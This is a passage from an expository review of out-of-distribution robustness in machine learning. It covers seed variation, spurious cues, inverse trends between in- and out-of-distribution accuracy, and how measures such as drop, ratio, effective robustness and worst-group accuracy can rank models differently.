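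Their medical evidence supports the same conclusion but is more limited. One case study compared ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning. Their results varied more on a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set (one-sided p = 0.007), although there were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary set. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on every familiar camera but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that relied on the predicted probabilities could therefore get different recommendations depending on which of the two it used.

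The other medical network classifies skin conditions. D'Amour and colleagues again made ten copies and compared their accuracy within four skin types. The copies' accuracy varied more than chance would suggest for one type (p = 0.03, 798 images) and was consistent with chance variation for the other three. With four independent tests, at least one p-value this low would occur by chance about 11% of the time, and D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

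Seeds also matter to a developer who will train a new model with whichever method scored best, because a published lead may come from a lucky run. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated this for medical imaging by adding seed variation to the usual sampling error. If each method's accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, even on an unlimited test set. Under their assumptions, a one-point lead would then favor the worse method about 24% of the time. They conclude that on test sets of realistic size, a lead must exceed three points to be convincing. Their one-point estimate comes from studies with fewer than 200 test cases each, and they expect less variation on larger sets.

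The variation between seeds can also grow with the shift. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports this for probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. The general pattern of decline was still the same for every seed.

### Tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital

The widest spread comes from Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides on which Miller and colleagues trained a range of networks and simpler models with many random seeds. Models with 95% ID accuracy had out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracies from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

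Random seeds don't explain all of the spread, which remained large after Miller and colleagues averaged each kind of model over ten training runs. Some of the differences must therefore come from the architecture or training settings. Pretraining on ImageNet did not reduce the spread. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced it significantly but did not remove it. Augmentation may have helped because the models differ in their sensitivity to staining and imaging, which vary between hospitals, but the experiment does not establish that cause.

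The test set itself may also contribute. Patches cut from the same slide look alike, and the test hospital supplied only ten slides, so thousands of patches amount to far fewer independent examples. Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 by replacing varied images with many altered versions of a few. This increased the variation in OOD accuracy much more when done to the test set than when done to the training set. Some of the 45-point range may therefore reflect those ten slides rather than the hospital's tissue in general. A developer with one new test hospital should also be cautious about small differences between models there.

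### When the higher score comes from the wrong cue

In all these cases, some of the models with a good ID score also did well on the shifted data. Under misspecification, however, different models have the best ID and OOD scores. The usual cause is a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on photos of cows on grass and camels on sand, which could learn to label any animal on grass a cow.

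Imagine a classifier for two animals that can use two cues. The background points to the correct animal in 95% of training photographs but only 30% of photographs from elsewhere. The animal's shape points to the correct one in 80% of both. When the cues agree, every model follows them; when they disagree, each model follows the background some fraction $w$ of the time. If the cues make their errors independently, then

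$$\text{ID accuracy} = 0.80 + 0.15w, \qquad \text{OOD accuracy} = 0.80 - 0.50w.$$

| How often the model follows the background when the cues disagree | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 80% |
| Half the time | 87.5% | 55% |
| Always | 95% | 30% |

A developer who selects by ID accuracy will choose the model that always follows the background. This choice loses more than three points of OOD accuracy for each point of ID accuracy it gains. More training photographs from the same source would not help, because following the background is the best policy for that source. If shape had been right 95% of the time in both places, models using either cue would have had the same ID accuracy, and the problem would have been underspecification.

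A model that relies on a spurious cue can still rank higher on shifted data. If the background were right in 85% of new photographs, the background model would lose ten points and still beat the shape model. The ranking reverses only when the background becomes less reliable than shape, here below 80%. This is one reason models can rely on spurious cues and still show accuracy on the line.

Medical data can plausibly contain such cues. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink improved accuracy on these photographs, but it would be absent if the classifier were used before a doctor examined the patient. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a hypothetical case based on Camelyon17, where slides from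 one hospital look pink and those from another look more purple. If one hospital mainly screened healthy people and the other treated cancer patients, colour would predict cancer, and using it would raise a model's score on a test set drawn from the same two hospitals.

Some experiments measure how much ID accuracy a model loses when it relies less on such a cue. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) studies preference learning, in which a model learns from judgments about which of two options is better. Adding selected pairs judged to be ties reduced the model's reliance on spurious features. Its ID accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.2%, while its accuracy on data where those features carried no information rose from 71.0% to 81.1%. A developer who compared only the ID scores would have rejected the model that did better on the shifted data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025)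 explains why ID accuracy can fall. A spurious feature is correlated with the real one, so it helps predict the label as long as the correlation lasts.

### Inverse trends on real datasets

Wenzel and colleagues found no inverse trend in any of their 172 dataset pairs. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that such studies missed inverse trends because they tested too narrow a range of models. Their main experiment used the Camelyon17 dataset and ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained with different seeds. Teney, Oh and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, a linear classifier, with ten new seeds for one to ten epochs. Counting the classifier from each epoch separately, this gave 1,000 classifiers.

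Within a single network, the new seeds made little difference, but more epochs nearly always went with slightly higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. The pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only the classifiers trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks on one graph. The points then formed a vertical streak, as in some of Wenzel and colleagues' plots. The networks differed so much in overall OOD accuracy that pooling them hid the trend within each one.

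To cover a wider range of accuracies, they also trained classifiers in sets of 24, with a penalty that pushed the members of each set to rely on different features. For each training image, the penalty compares the classifiers' gradients, which measure how each output would respond to small changes in the features. The penalty is larger when the gradients point in similar directions. The accuracies of these classifiers varied much more. On some of the networks, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, so a developer who chose the model with the highest ID accuracy would have missed the one with the highest OOD accuracy.

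Teney and colleagues then tested five more datasets with ordinary training methods, ten seeds and a measurement after every epoch. They count inverse patterns on four of the five, but the patterns differ a great deal in strength:

| Dataset and task | Relation between ID and OOD performance |
|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts from a later period, by subject | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds, two kinds of bird on two kinds of background | Clear trade-off |
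| CivilComments, toxic or harmless online comments | Pronounced with fine-tuning, minimal when only a linear classifier was trained |
| Yearbook portraits from a later period, by sex | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| Hospital records from a later period, by readmission | Mostly positive |

Waterbirds is weak evidence about natural shifts because it is a synthetic dataset, whose makers linked bird and background in the training set and removed the link in the test set. For Waterbirds and CivilComments, the OOD measure was also worst-group accuracy, so the comparison changes both the data and the metric. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8% by giving more weight in training to photographs that seemed to go against the background cue, which suggests how much the cue matters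 there. The scientific abstracts are the most persuasive case for model selection, because the shift is natural and the trade-off appeared both between training methods and between epochs of a single run.

The Camelyon17 evidence has other limits. Among ordinarily trained classifiers, ID accuracy differed so little that the trend is hard to see without enlarging the plots. At 98.7% accuracy, even 10,000 independent test images leave an uncertainty of about 0.2 points either way. Many developers would call such models tied, and in practice the problem would look like underspecification. Still, if the models with higher ID accuracy consistently do worse on shifted data, always picking the top scorer is worse than picking at random. The trade-off is obvious among the classifiers whose ID accuracies vary widely, but Teney and colleagues chose the penalty strength because it produced that variation,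 and few developers would shortlist such models.

The trade-off also isn't fixed for a given task. Teney and colleagues note that the best published methods for Camelyon17 exceed the highest ID and OOD accuracies in their own experiments by building in additional knowledge of the task. They also say it is difficult to estimate how common inverse trends are. Their experiments show that these trends can occur in real data, but not that a developer facing an unknown shift should expect one.

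Their criticism of research methods is stronger. If researchers discard every model with less than the best ID accuracy, they cannot find out whether any of the discarded models did better on OOD data. Teney and colleagues give the example of Spawrious, a benchmark for spurious cues. Its makers tuned every method for ID performance and then reported no correlation between ID and OOD results. All the methods had ID scores of 98% to 99%, so the experiment could hardly have revealed a correlation.

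The choice of datasets could have a similar effect. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious cues, and show that a strong positive trend should not appear when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined have such a trend, so they conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for testing whether a method avoids spurious cues. The finding could also mean that harmful reversals are uncommon in the data researchers collect. Both could be true, and we still would not know how often reversals occur in use. Averages may also hide some reversals, since *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports inverse trends within large subsets of standard OOD test sets.

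### Memorized errors in the labels

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) study models that fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones. The relevant features cannot explain a wrong label, so the model has to memorize it using nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. This may do little harm on ID data, but a shift in the nuisance features can change the model's answers.

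They tested this on FMoW satellite images, using a version of the training data with an artificial link between region and label. They corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and trained more than 400 networks with different architectures, widths and settings. They used FMoW's standard OOD test images, on which Miller and colleagues had found a close positive trend.

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Trend between ID and OOD accuracy |
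|---|---|---|
| Clean | Perfect | Positive |
| Noisy | Perfect | Inverse |
| Noisy | Imperfect, for example because training stopped early | Positive but weaker |

Neither noise nor the artificial link between region and label was therefore enough on its own. In a further experiment, on handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the label, the trend was positive with little label noise and became negative as the noise increased.

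Sanyal and colleagues also prove a result for linear classifiers. A classifier computes a weighted sum of the features, and the sign of the sum is its answer. Suppose the shift leaves the relevant features alone and adds a random amount, with noise parameter $\sigma$, to each nuisance feature. The proof needs three conditions:

- The classifier uses $k$ nuisance features, and the sizes of their weights all lie between $\tau$ and $M$.
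- On average, the shift pushes the weighted sum down. The strength of this push, relative to the total size of the nuisance weights, is at least $\gamma$.
- No positive sum exceeds $\tau\gamma k$, so the average push is large enough to overturn it.

If $C$ is the largest positive sum, the shift then reverses any given positive answer with probability at least

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

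The average push grows in proportion to $k$, while the random part grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$. With $\tau = M = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $C = 2$, the guaranteed probability is 22% for 50 nuisance features and 99% for 100. The third condition is strict, but Sanyal and colleagues also prove a version that allows some answers to have larger sums.

More data can lower OOD accuracy when labels are noisy, because at a constant error rate a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize. In simulations with one relevant feature and 299 nuisance features, adding data with noisy labels raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy, while adding data with clean labels raised both. The satellite experiment is an extreme case because it combined very heavy label noise with an artificial cue, and it would be wrong to expect a reversal from a few mislabelled images. The result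 matters most to developers who train large networks to fit automatically collected labels perfectly.

### When the link between source and label changes

A model that relies on a spurious cue usually does badly on the groups where the cue is wrong, so selecting models by worst-group accuracy may seem safer than selecting by average accuracy. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for text from two sources in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*. Half of their training examples came from each source and half had positive labels, but positive labels were about four times as common in one source as in the other, which implies rates of about 80% and 20%. They swapped the two rates in the OOD test set. A classifier that recognized only the source could score 80% on ID data and 20% on OOD data, although the overall mix of sources and labels had not changed.

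The tasks were to find drug abuse in clinical notes, predict hospital deaths and detect hate speech. Tan and colleagues chose training settings and checkpoints by worst-group accuracy on validation data, and repeated the standard training method with five seeds. Across these runs, ID worst-group accuracy did not reliably predict OOD worst-group accuracy. The OOD figure averaged 83%, 37% and 51% on the three tasks, respectively. They also report that ID worst-group accuracy was an unreliable predictor on three other datasets, where sex, race or genre replaced the source.

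Five runs of one method are likely to score about the same, so this finding does not rule out a useful trend among more varied models. The results during training are more troubling, because ID worst-group accuracy was high from early on while OOD worst-group accuracy rose slowly or fell. No checkpoint performed nearly as well on the OOD data as on the ID data, so even a developer with labelled OOD data could not have found a satisfactory one. Discarding training examples until label and source were unrelated raised OOD worst-group accuracy from 57% to 65%, averaged over the three tasks, which supports the explanation that the models had learned to use the source as a cue.

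OOD worst-group accuracy depended closely on how far the link between source and label had moved, with a straight-line fit giving an R-squared of 0.86 to 0.97. A developer could use this relationship to estimate how quickly a given model will deteriorate, if someone monitors the link in the incoming data, but could not use it to rank models that haven't been through the same test. Tan and colleagues created the shift by resampling and tried only one direction of change, so the relationship may not hold for other shifts.

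## Which measures of robustness are there, and which model does each favour?

The same test results can favour either of two models, depending on how one compares them. In a hypothetical example from Taori and colleagues, model A is right on 80% of in-distribution (ID) examples and 75% of out-of-distribution (OOD) examples, while model B is right on 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both test sets, but its accuracy falls by 14 percentage points under the shift, while A's falls by 5. Taori and colleagues therefore call A the more robust model, although anyone choosing one to use would probably pick B.

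| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD accuracy | $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ | 75% | 76% | B |
| Absolute drop | $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ | 5 points | 14 points | A |
| Ratio | $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}} / \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}$ | 0.94 | 0.84 | A |
| Effective robustness | $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}} - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}})$ | +6.3 points | −7.2 points | A |

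In the last row, $\beta(x)$ is the OOD accuracy one would expect of an ordinary model with ID accuracy $x$. Taori and colleagues take it from the line they fitted on logit axes to their standard models, the 78 without extra training data or special training for robustness. With intercept $a$ and slope $b$, the line is

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x) = a + b\,\mathrm{logit}(x).$$

They then convert the line's prediction back to an accuracy and subtract it from the model's actual OOD accuracy. The table uses an invented baseline with $a = -0.6$ and $b = 1$. A's ID accuracy of 80% is 1.39 in logits, so the line predicts 0.79, or 68.7%. B's ID accuracy is 2.20 in logits, so the line predicts 1.60, or 83.2%. A's actual OOD accuracy is above its predicted value, and B's is below.

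Which model ranks higher hardly depends on the invented numbers. B leads A by one point on the shifted data, so A has the higher effective robustness under any baseline that predicts a model with 90% ID accuracy will beat one with 80% by more than one point on that data.

### Deployers and researchers

Someone deploying a model needs to know its OOD accuracy, provided that the shifted test set resembles the data the model will be used on. B's one-point lead could be due to chance, since even with 10,000 test examples each accuracy is uncertain by almost a point either way. But B would also do better if some of the later data resembled the training data. On an even mix of the two, B would be right 83% of the time and A 77.5%. B's large drop in accuracy matters mainly for planning, because a company that had hired enough staff to correct errors in 10% of cases would find errors in 24%.

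A researcher with a new training method wants to know whether it changes a model's response to the shift. OOD accuracy can't show this, because anything that raises ID accuracy usually raises OOD accuracy too. Taori and colleagues found that papers typically claimed better robustness based on higher accuracy on a shifted test set, and that in many cases the higher ID accuracy was enough to explain the gain.

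A's method would be worth studying even though B is the better model today. A lies 0.31 logits above the invented baseline. A model with 90% ID accuracy that was the same distance above the baseline would score 87% on the shifted data, 11 points more than B. It is unclear whether anyone could build such a model. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work in which pretrained models had effective robustness at first but lost it after full fine-tuning.

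### Drops and ratios

The absolute drop is the easiest measure to compute, because it requires no other models. Some other measures rank models in the same order. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models* (2025), for example, uses each model's distance from the line on which ID and OOD accuracy are equal, which is the drop divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The study reports the change in overall accuracy separately, because the distance does not measure it.

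Ranking models by their drops makes sense only if we expect a model with ten more points of ID accuracy to have ten more points of OOD accuracy too. Ranking them by the ratio of the two accuracies assumes that OOD accuracy should rise in proportion to ID accuracy. Trends that are straight on logit axes generally fit neither assumption. The four models in the next table lie exactly on the invented baseline, so each has an effective robustness of zero.

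| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Drop | Ratio of accuracies | Error rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45.2% | 14.8 points | 0.75 | 1.37 |
| 80% | 68.7% | 11.3 points | 0.86 | 1.57 |
| 90% | 83.2% | 6.8 points | 0.92 | 1.68 |
| 98% | 96.4% | 1.6 points | 0.98 | 1.79 |

The more accurate models look more robust by the drop or the ratio, but less robust by the growth in error rate. A researcher could therefore reach either conclusion from these four models by choosing the formula. The drop and the ratio can also make very poor models look robust. A classifier that guesses at random between two labels has 50% accuracy everywhere, so its drop is zero and its ratio is a perfect 1.

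The ratio does correct one fault of the drop, which counts a ten-point loss the same whatever the model's original accuracy. A model that falls from 90% to 80% accuracy keeps eight-ninths of its correct answers, but one that falls from 30% to 20% keeps only two-thirds. *CHAOS* (2025), a benchmark for models that interpret charts, combines the ratio and the drop in one score for this reason. If two models have the same drop, the one with the lower original accuracy gets the lower score.

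Corso and colleagues use the ratio by itself and average it over two natural shifts and one synthetic one. They wanted to separate robustness from accuracy, as effective robustness does, but without relying on the linear trend, which they noted was weak on some datasets. Their average can hide a failure on one shift, because a model with ratios of 1, 1 and 0.4 gets the same score as one with 0.8 on all three.

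The choice between the ratio and effective robustness can reverse a finding. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) trained small image networks, for different lengths of time, to copy where a pretrained network directs its attention in each picture. Across 15 runs, longer training went with a higher ratio of OOD to ID accuracy (correlation 0.98) but lower effective robustness, measured as height above a fitted baseline (correlation between −0.56 and −0.85). The baseline is weak, because it was fitted to only 24 models with a narrow range of accuracies.

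The two measures agree when the models have equal ID accuracy. Ponnock used checkpoints saved throughout training to compare the copying networks with fine-tuned ones at the same ID accuracy. In the original comparison, where accuracies differed, the fine-tuned networks had led by 1.8 to 5.8 points on the ratio. At a matched accuracy of about 88%, the difference was at most half a point, and its direction varied between seeds. Developers who keep their checkpoints can make the same comparison without fitting a baseline. They should also check the formula in any paper they compare with, since Ponnock, for example, calls the ratio "effective robustness".

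### When the new data are simply harder

A drop can come from harder data as well as from unfamiliar data. Koh and colleagues separated the two for tissue slides by adding slides from the test hospital to the training set. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, turned this idea into a measure. They work with domains, such as book reviews or airline reviews, and use three scores:

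- $SS$ is the score of a model trained and tested on the source domain.
- $ST$ is its score after training on the source domain and testing on the target domain.
- $TT$ is its score after training and testing on the target domain.

The source drop, $SS - ST$, is the ordinary absolute drop. The target drop, $TT - ST$, is the accuracy the model loses by not having trained on the target domain. The two are related by

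$$\underbrace{SS - ST}_{\text{source drop}} = \underbrace{TT - ST}_{\text{target drop}} + \underbrace{SS - TT}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}.$$

Their example shows four possible combinations:

| $SS$ | $ST$ | $TT$ | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |
| 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 |
| 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −5 |

In the second row, the model loses 15 points but still does better than one trained on the target domain, so unfamiliar data can't be the cause of the drop. In the third row, the score rises by 15 points, so a developer might see no problem, but training on the target domain would have added another five.

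Calderon and colleagues measured both drops on seven language tasks, each with several domains. They tested 12 models fine-tuned on a source domain and nine large language models given at most a few worked examples in the prompt, covering more than 14,000 shifts in total. For the fine-tuned models, both drops were positive in more than half of the shifts on most tasks, so accuracy usually fell on unfamiliar data. But the difference in difficulty accounted for at least 75% of the variation in source drop on five of the seven tasks, and for at most 60% of the variation in target drop on any task. Some of this contrast follows from the definition of source drop, which has the difference in difficulty as one of its two terms. Even so, a large source drop on a single hard test set is poor evidence that a model is fragile. Calderon and colleagues conclude that studies based on deliberately hard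 test sets had exaggerated the problem.

They also found that the problem was severe in aspect-based sentiment analysis, where a model has to identify opinions about particular features, such as a laptop's battery. Fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large averaged 73.3 within a domain and 49.4 across domains. Every domain served equally often as source and target, so differences in difficulty cancel out of these averages.

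The same task provides a real case much like models A and B. On a smaller set of examples, the best fine-tuned model scored 74.4 within a domain and 47.2 across domains, while GPT-4 scored 51.0 and 47.9. (For GPT-4, the source domain was just the domain of the four examples in the prompt.) A user with text from a new domain would have found the two about equally good, and a user with text from the original domain would have been much better off with the fine-tuned model. Comparing drops would still strongly favour GPT-4, whose score fell by 3.1 points, against 27.2 for the fine-tuned model. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are of historical interest, but drops can mislead in the same way with newer models.

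Target drop is more useful for understanding a shift than for choosing a model. Measuring it requires enough labelled target data to train on, and a developer with such data would normally use them to train the final model. A small target drop can also mean that the model learns the target task badly even when trained on target data.

### Accuracy on the worst group

An overall OOD accuracy depends on the mix of groups in the test set. Worst-group accuracy does not:

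$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{worst}}(f) = \min_{g}\ \mathrm{acc}_g(f),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_g(f)$ is the model's accuracy on group $g$. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, explain what this protects against. Suppose the groups stay the same but their proportions change in an unknown way. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it's lowest when all the data come from the worst group. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a floor for every possible mix of the known groups, though not for a group that was missing from the test.

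The overall accuracies of A and B don't determine which has the better worst-group accuracy. Suppose that 80% of the shifted test images come from cities and 20% from villages. A could have 76% accuracy on city images and 71% on village images, for 75% overall, while B has 81% and 56%, for 76% overall. A's worst-group accuracy is 15 points higher, but B is right more often when fewer than a quarter of the images come from villages. A deployer who expects a stable mix and cares only about the total number of errors should choose B, while one who doesn't know the future mix, or who must provide villagers with a working system, should choose A.

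Worst-group accuracy is unreliable when the groups are small. If a model has a true accuracy of 70% on each of ten groups, and each group has 100 test images, its lowest measured accuracy will be about 63% on average, by chance alone. Using more groups, or smaller ones, will tend to lower the worst-group accuracy measured for the same model.

Raising worst-group accuracy can also worsen other things that users care about. Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. They found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision. Precision for a class is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right, and worst-case precision is the lowest precision for any class. In an invented example of how this trade-off can happen, a test screens 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are ill,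 and the two groups are the ill and the healthy.

| | Cautious model | Eager model |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients it detects | 30 of 50 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Healthy patients it clears | 931 of 950 (98%) | 760 of 950 (80%) |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Share of its alarms that are right | 61% | 17% |

The eager model's worst-group accuracy is 20 points higher, but five of every six patients it flags are healthy. Whether that's acceptable depends on what happens to patients after the model flags them.

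### Accuracy on the worst video frame

A classifier may recognize an object in one frame of a video and fail on an almost identical frame a moment later. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, measured this with 3,139 short sequences from two video collections. They chose a random anchor frame from each video and took up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way. Objects and cameras can move far in that time, so four expert annotators compared each frame with its anchor and discarded about a fifth of the pairs as too different or wrongly labelled.

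The model gets credit for a sequence only if it is right on every remaining frame. Let $S_i$ contain the frames that the annotators accepted within $k$ frames of anchor $i$, and let $y_i$ be the correct label. Over $N$ sequences, the accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{pm}\text{-}k}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{x \in S_i} \mathbf{1}[f(x) = y_i].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a single mistake makes the minimum 0. The name pm-$k$ stands for "plus or minus $k$ frames". The results below are some of those on YTBB-Robust, the test set from YouTube videos.

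| Model | Anchor frame | Worst frame | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 57.0% | 43.8% | 13.2 |
| The same, with noise added to training images | 62.3% | 45.7% | 16.6 |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarially trained | 53.6% | 43.2% | 10.4 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on video frames | 91.4% | 82.0% | 9.4 |

Among the first three models, the adversarially trained one has the smallest drop but the lowest accuracy on both kinds of frame, while the noise-trained one has the largest drop and the highest accuracy. Their worst-frame accuracies are close to tied, since each is uncertain by about two points, so comparing their drops overstates the practical difference. Fine-tuning on video frames has a much larger effect, nearly doubling worst-frame accuracy compared with the ordinary ResNet-50.

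Worst-frame accuracy suits a system that has to act on every frame, such as a driver-assistance camera. It's too strict for an application that can take a vote over several frames. It also depends on the number of frames. A model that made independent errors on 1% of frames would fail on at least one of 20 frames 18% of the time, so scores are comparable only for the same $k$. (The errors on real neighbouring frames are not independent, which makes the effect smaller.)

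*Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (2019) uses a milder measure, the probability that a model is right on a nearby frame given that it was right on the first. Shankar and colleagues report that the best models in that study lost only about 3% of their accuracy within 0.3 seconds. Their own best model lost 8.2 points on frames from the same video collection, even though they had removed the frames that differed most. The worst-case rule is a likely reason for the larger loss. Tests that reword a question for a language model check for similar consistency.

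### Gains above the baseline and gains over another model

A model can beat the baseline and still be a bad choice. Some of the 204 ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues tested in 2020 make this plain:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), 300 million extra images | 88.3% | +1.1 |
| ResNet-152, trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | +2.1 |
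| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | −0.8 |
| GoogLeNet, standard | 69.8% | +1.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on blurred images | 31.9% | +1.3 |

The network trained on blurred images has higher effective robustness than NoisyStudent but much lower accuracy on ImageNetV2. It scores 31.9% on ImageNet, and standard models lose accuracy on ImageNetV2, so with an effective robustness of 1.3 points it can score at most about 33% there. NoisyStudent scores about 81%. GoogLeNet, which had no robustness training, is a point above the line, so values around one point are within the ordinary scatter of standard models.

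To guard against such cases, Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness. If $f'$ is the model that results from applying some intervention to $f$, its relative robustness is

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f') - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f).$$

They consider an intervention useful only if both effective and relative robustness are positive. For models A and B, the answer depends on which came first. If a developer made B by changing how A was trained, the relative robustness is +1 point. If A came from B, it's −1 point, although effective robustness has risen by 13.5. Writing $\rho$ for effective robustness, one can split the change into two parts:

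$$\tau(f') = \big[\rho(f') - \rho(f)\big] + \big[\beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f')) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f))\big].$$

The first part is the gain in effective robustness. The second is the change in OOD accuracy that the baseline predicts from the change in ID accuracy. From B to A, the second part is −14.5 points and outweighs the first.

On video frames, adversarial training produced positive effective robustness but negative relative robustness. With anchor frames as the ID data and worst frames as the OOD data, the adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the other test set by Shankar and colleagues. The adversarially trained variants of ResNet-50 averaged +4.3 points of effective robustness and −8.5 points of relative robustness, so a user would have had more correct worst-frame predictions from the ordinary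 ResNet-50. If the ordinary network was on the baseline, the variants' lower anchor accuracy reduced their worst-frame accuracy by about 12.8 points, and their better response to the shift recovered 4.3. On YTBB-Robust, the variants were nearly as accurate on worst frames as the ordinary network, with averages of +3.9 effective and −0.7 relative.

The two measures can rank even useful interventions differently. On the anchor frames of YTBB-Robust, with ImageNet as the ID data, training ResNet-50 on greyscale images gave it 6.9 points of effective robustness and 1.8 points of relative robustness. Training it on heavily compressed images gave it 5.4 and 6.3 points, respectively. A deployer should prefer the second model, whose OOD accuracy was 4.5 points higher. Neither intervention's gains carried over consistently to the other natural shifts.

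Taori and colleagues concluded that the robustness methods of the time brought little or no benefit on natural shifts between datasets. An exception was one adversarially trained model, which reached an effective robustness of +22.7 and a relative robustness of +5.7 on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several of the shifts, and it did not always help. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images, for example, had an effective robustness of −0.2 on ImageNetV2. Cutting the ImageNet training set to as little as 1/32 of its size lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

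Relative robustness is measured against a base model. A reviewer of the paper by Taori and colleagues pointed out that the choice of base model is unclear when the intervention is a new architecture. A deployer can reasonably use the model that the new one would replace.

### How the baseline affects the result

Effective robustness depends on the curve that researchers fit. Suppose the true trend were the invented logit baseline, but they fitted a straight line to ordinary percentages, using models with ID accuracies between 60% and 80%. A line through the two ends of that range, extended to 95%, would predict an OOD accuracy of 86.4%. An ordinary model would score 91.2% and so seem to have almost five points of effective robustness. The logit scale removes this particular error, but any curve is less trustworthy outside the range of the models used to fit it. Taori and colleagues show the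 line's uncertainty by refitting it 1,000 times to random resamples of their standard models.

On ImageNet-A, even the logit line fits poorly, because the trend bends at the accuracy of ResNet-50, the network used to select the dataset's photographs. Among the most accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A single line would pass above the models near ResNet-50 and below those at both ends, giving standard models large negative or positive robustness values only because of their place on the curve. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted one line on each side of ResNet-50's accuracy. Against that baseline, robustness interventions made little difference.

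The drop in accuracy would mislead here too. Among accurate models, the gap between ImageNet and ImageNet-A shrinks by at least seven points for each additional point of ImageNet accuracy, which could be mistaken for rapid progress in robustness. Taori and colleagues mention a similar case in language, a test of common-sense inference called Swag that researchers had filtered against existing models. When they released it, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

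One reviewer wasn't convinced that the proposed baseline was the best one, and asked what users should do if a future dataset doesn't fit the logit line either. Another agreed with the concern, but replied that researchers can be expected to look at their data before fitting a line, and that a bad fit may reveal something interesting about a test set. That's reasonable advice for researchers who can plot dozens of models, but a developer with three candidates can't tell whether the trend is straight, and would do better to report both accuracies for each.

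Effective robustness also depends on the choice of baseline models. Suppose a different set of standard models had produced a line with the same slope but an intercept of −0.2 instead of −0.6. The expected OOD accuracies would be 76.6% for A and 88.1% for B, and A's effective robustness would fall from +6.3 to −1.6 points. A would still be ahead of B, but a paper about A would report that it had no effective robustness. The problem is greatest for models trained on different data, and some baselines use several ID test sets to address it.

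## How can models trained on different data be compared for robustness?

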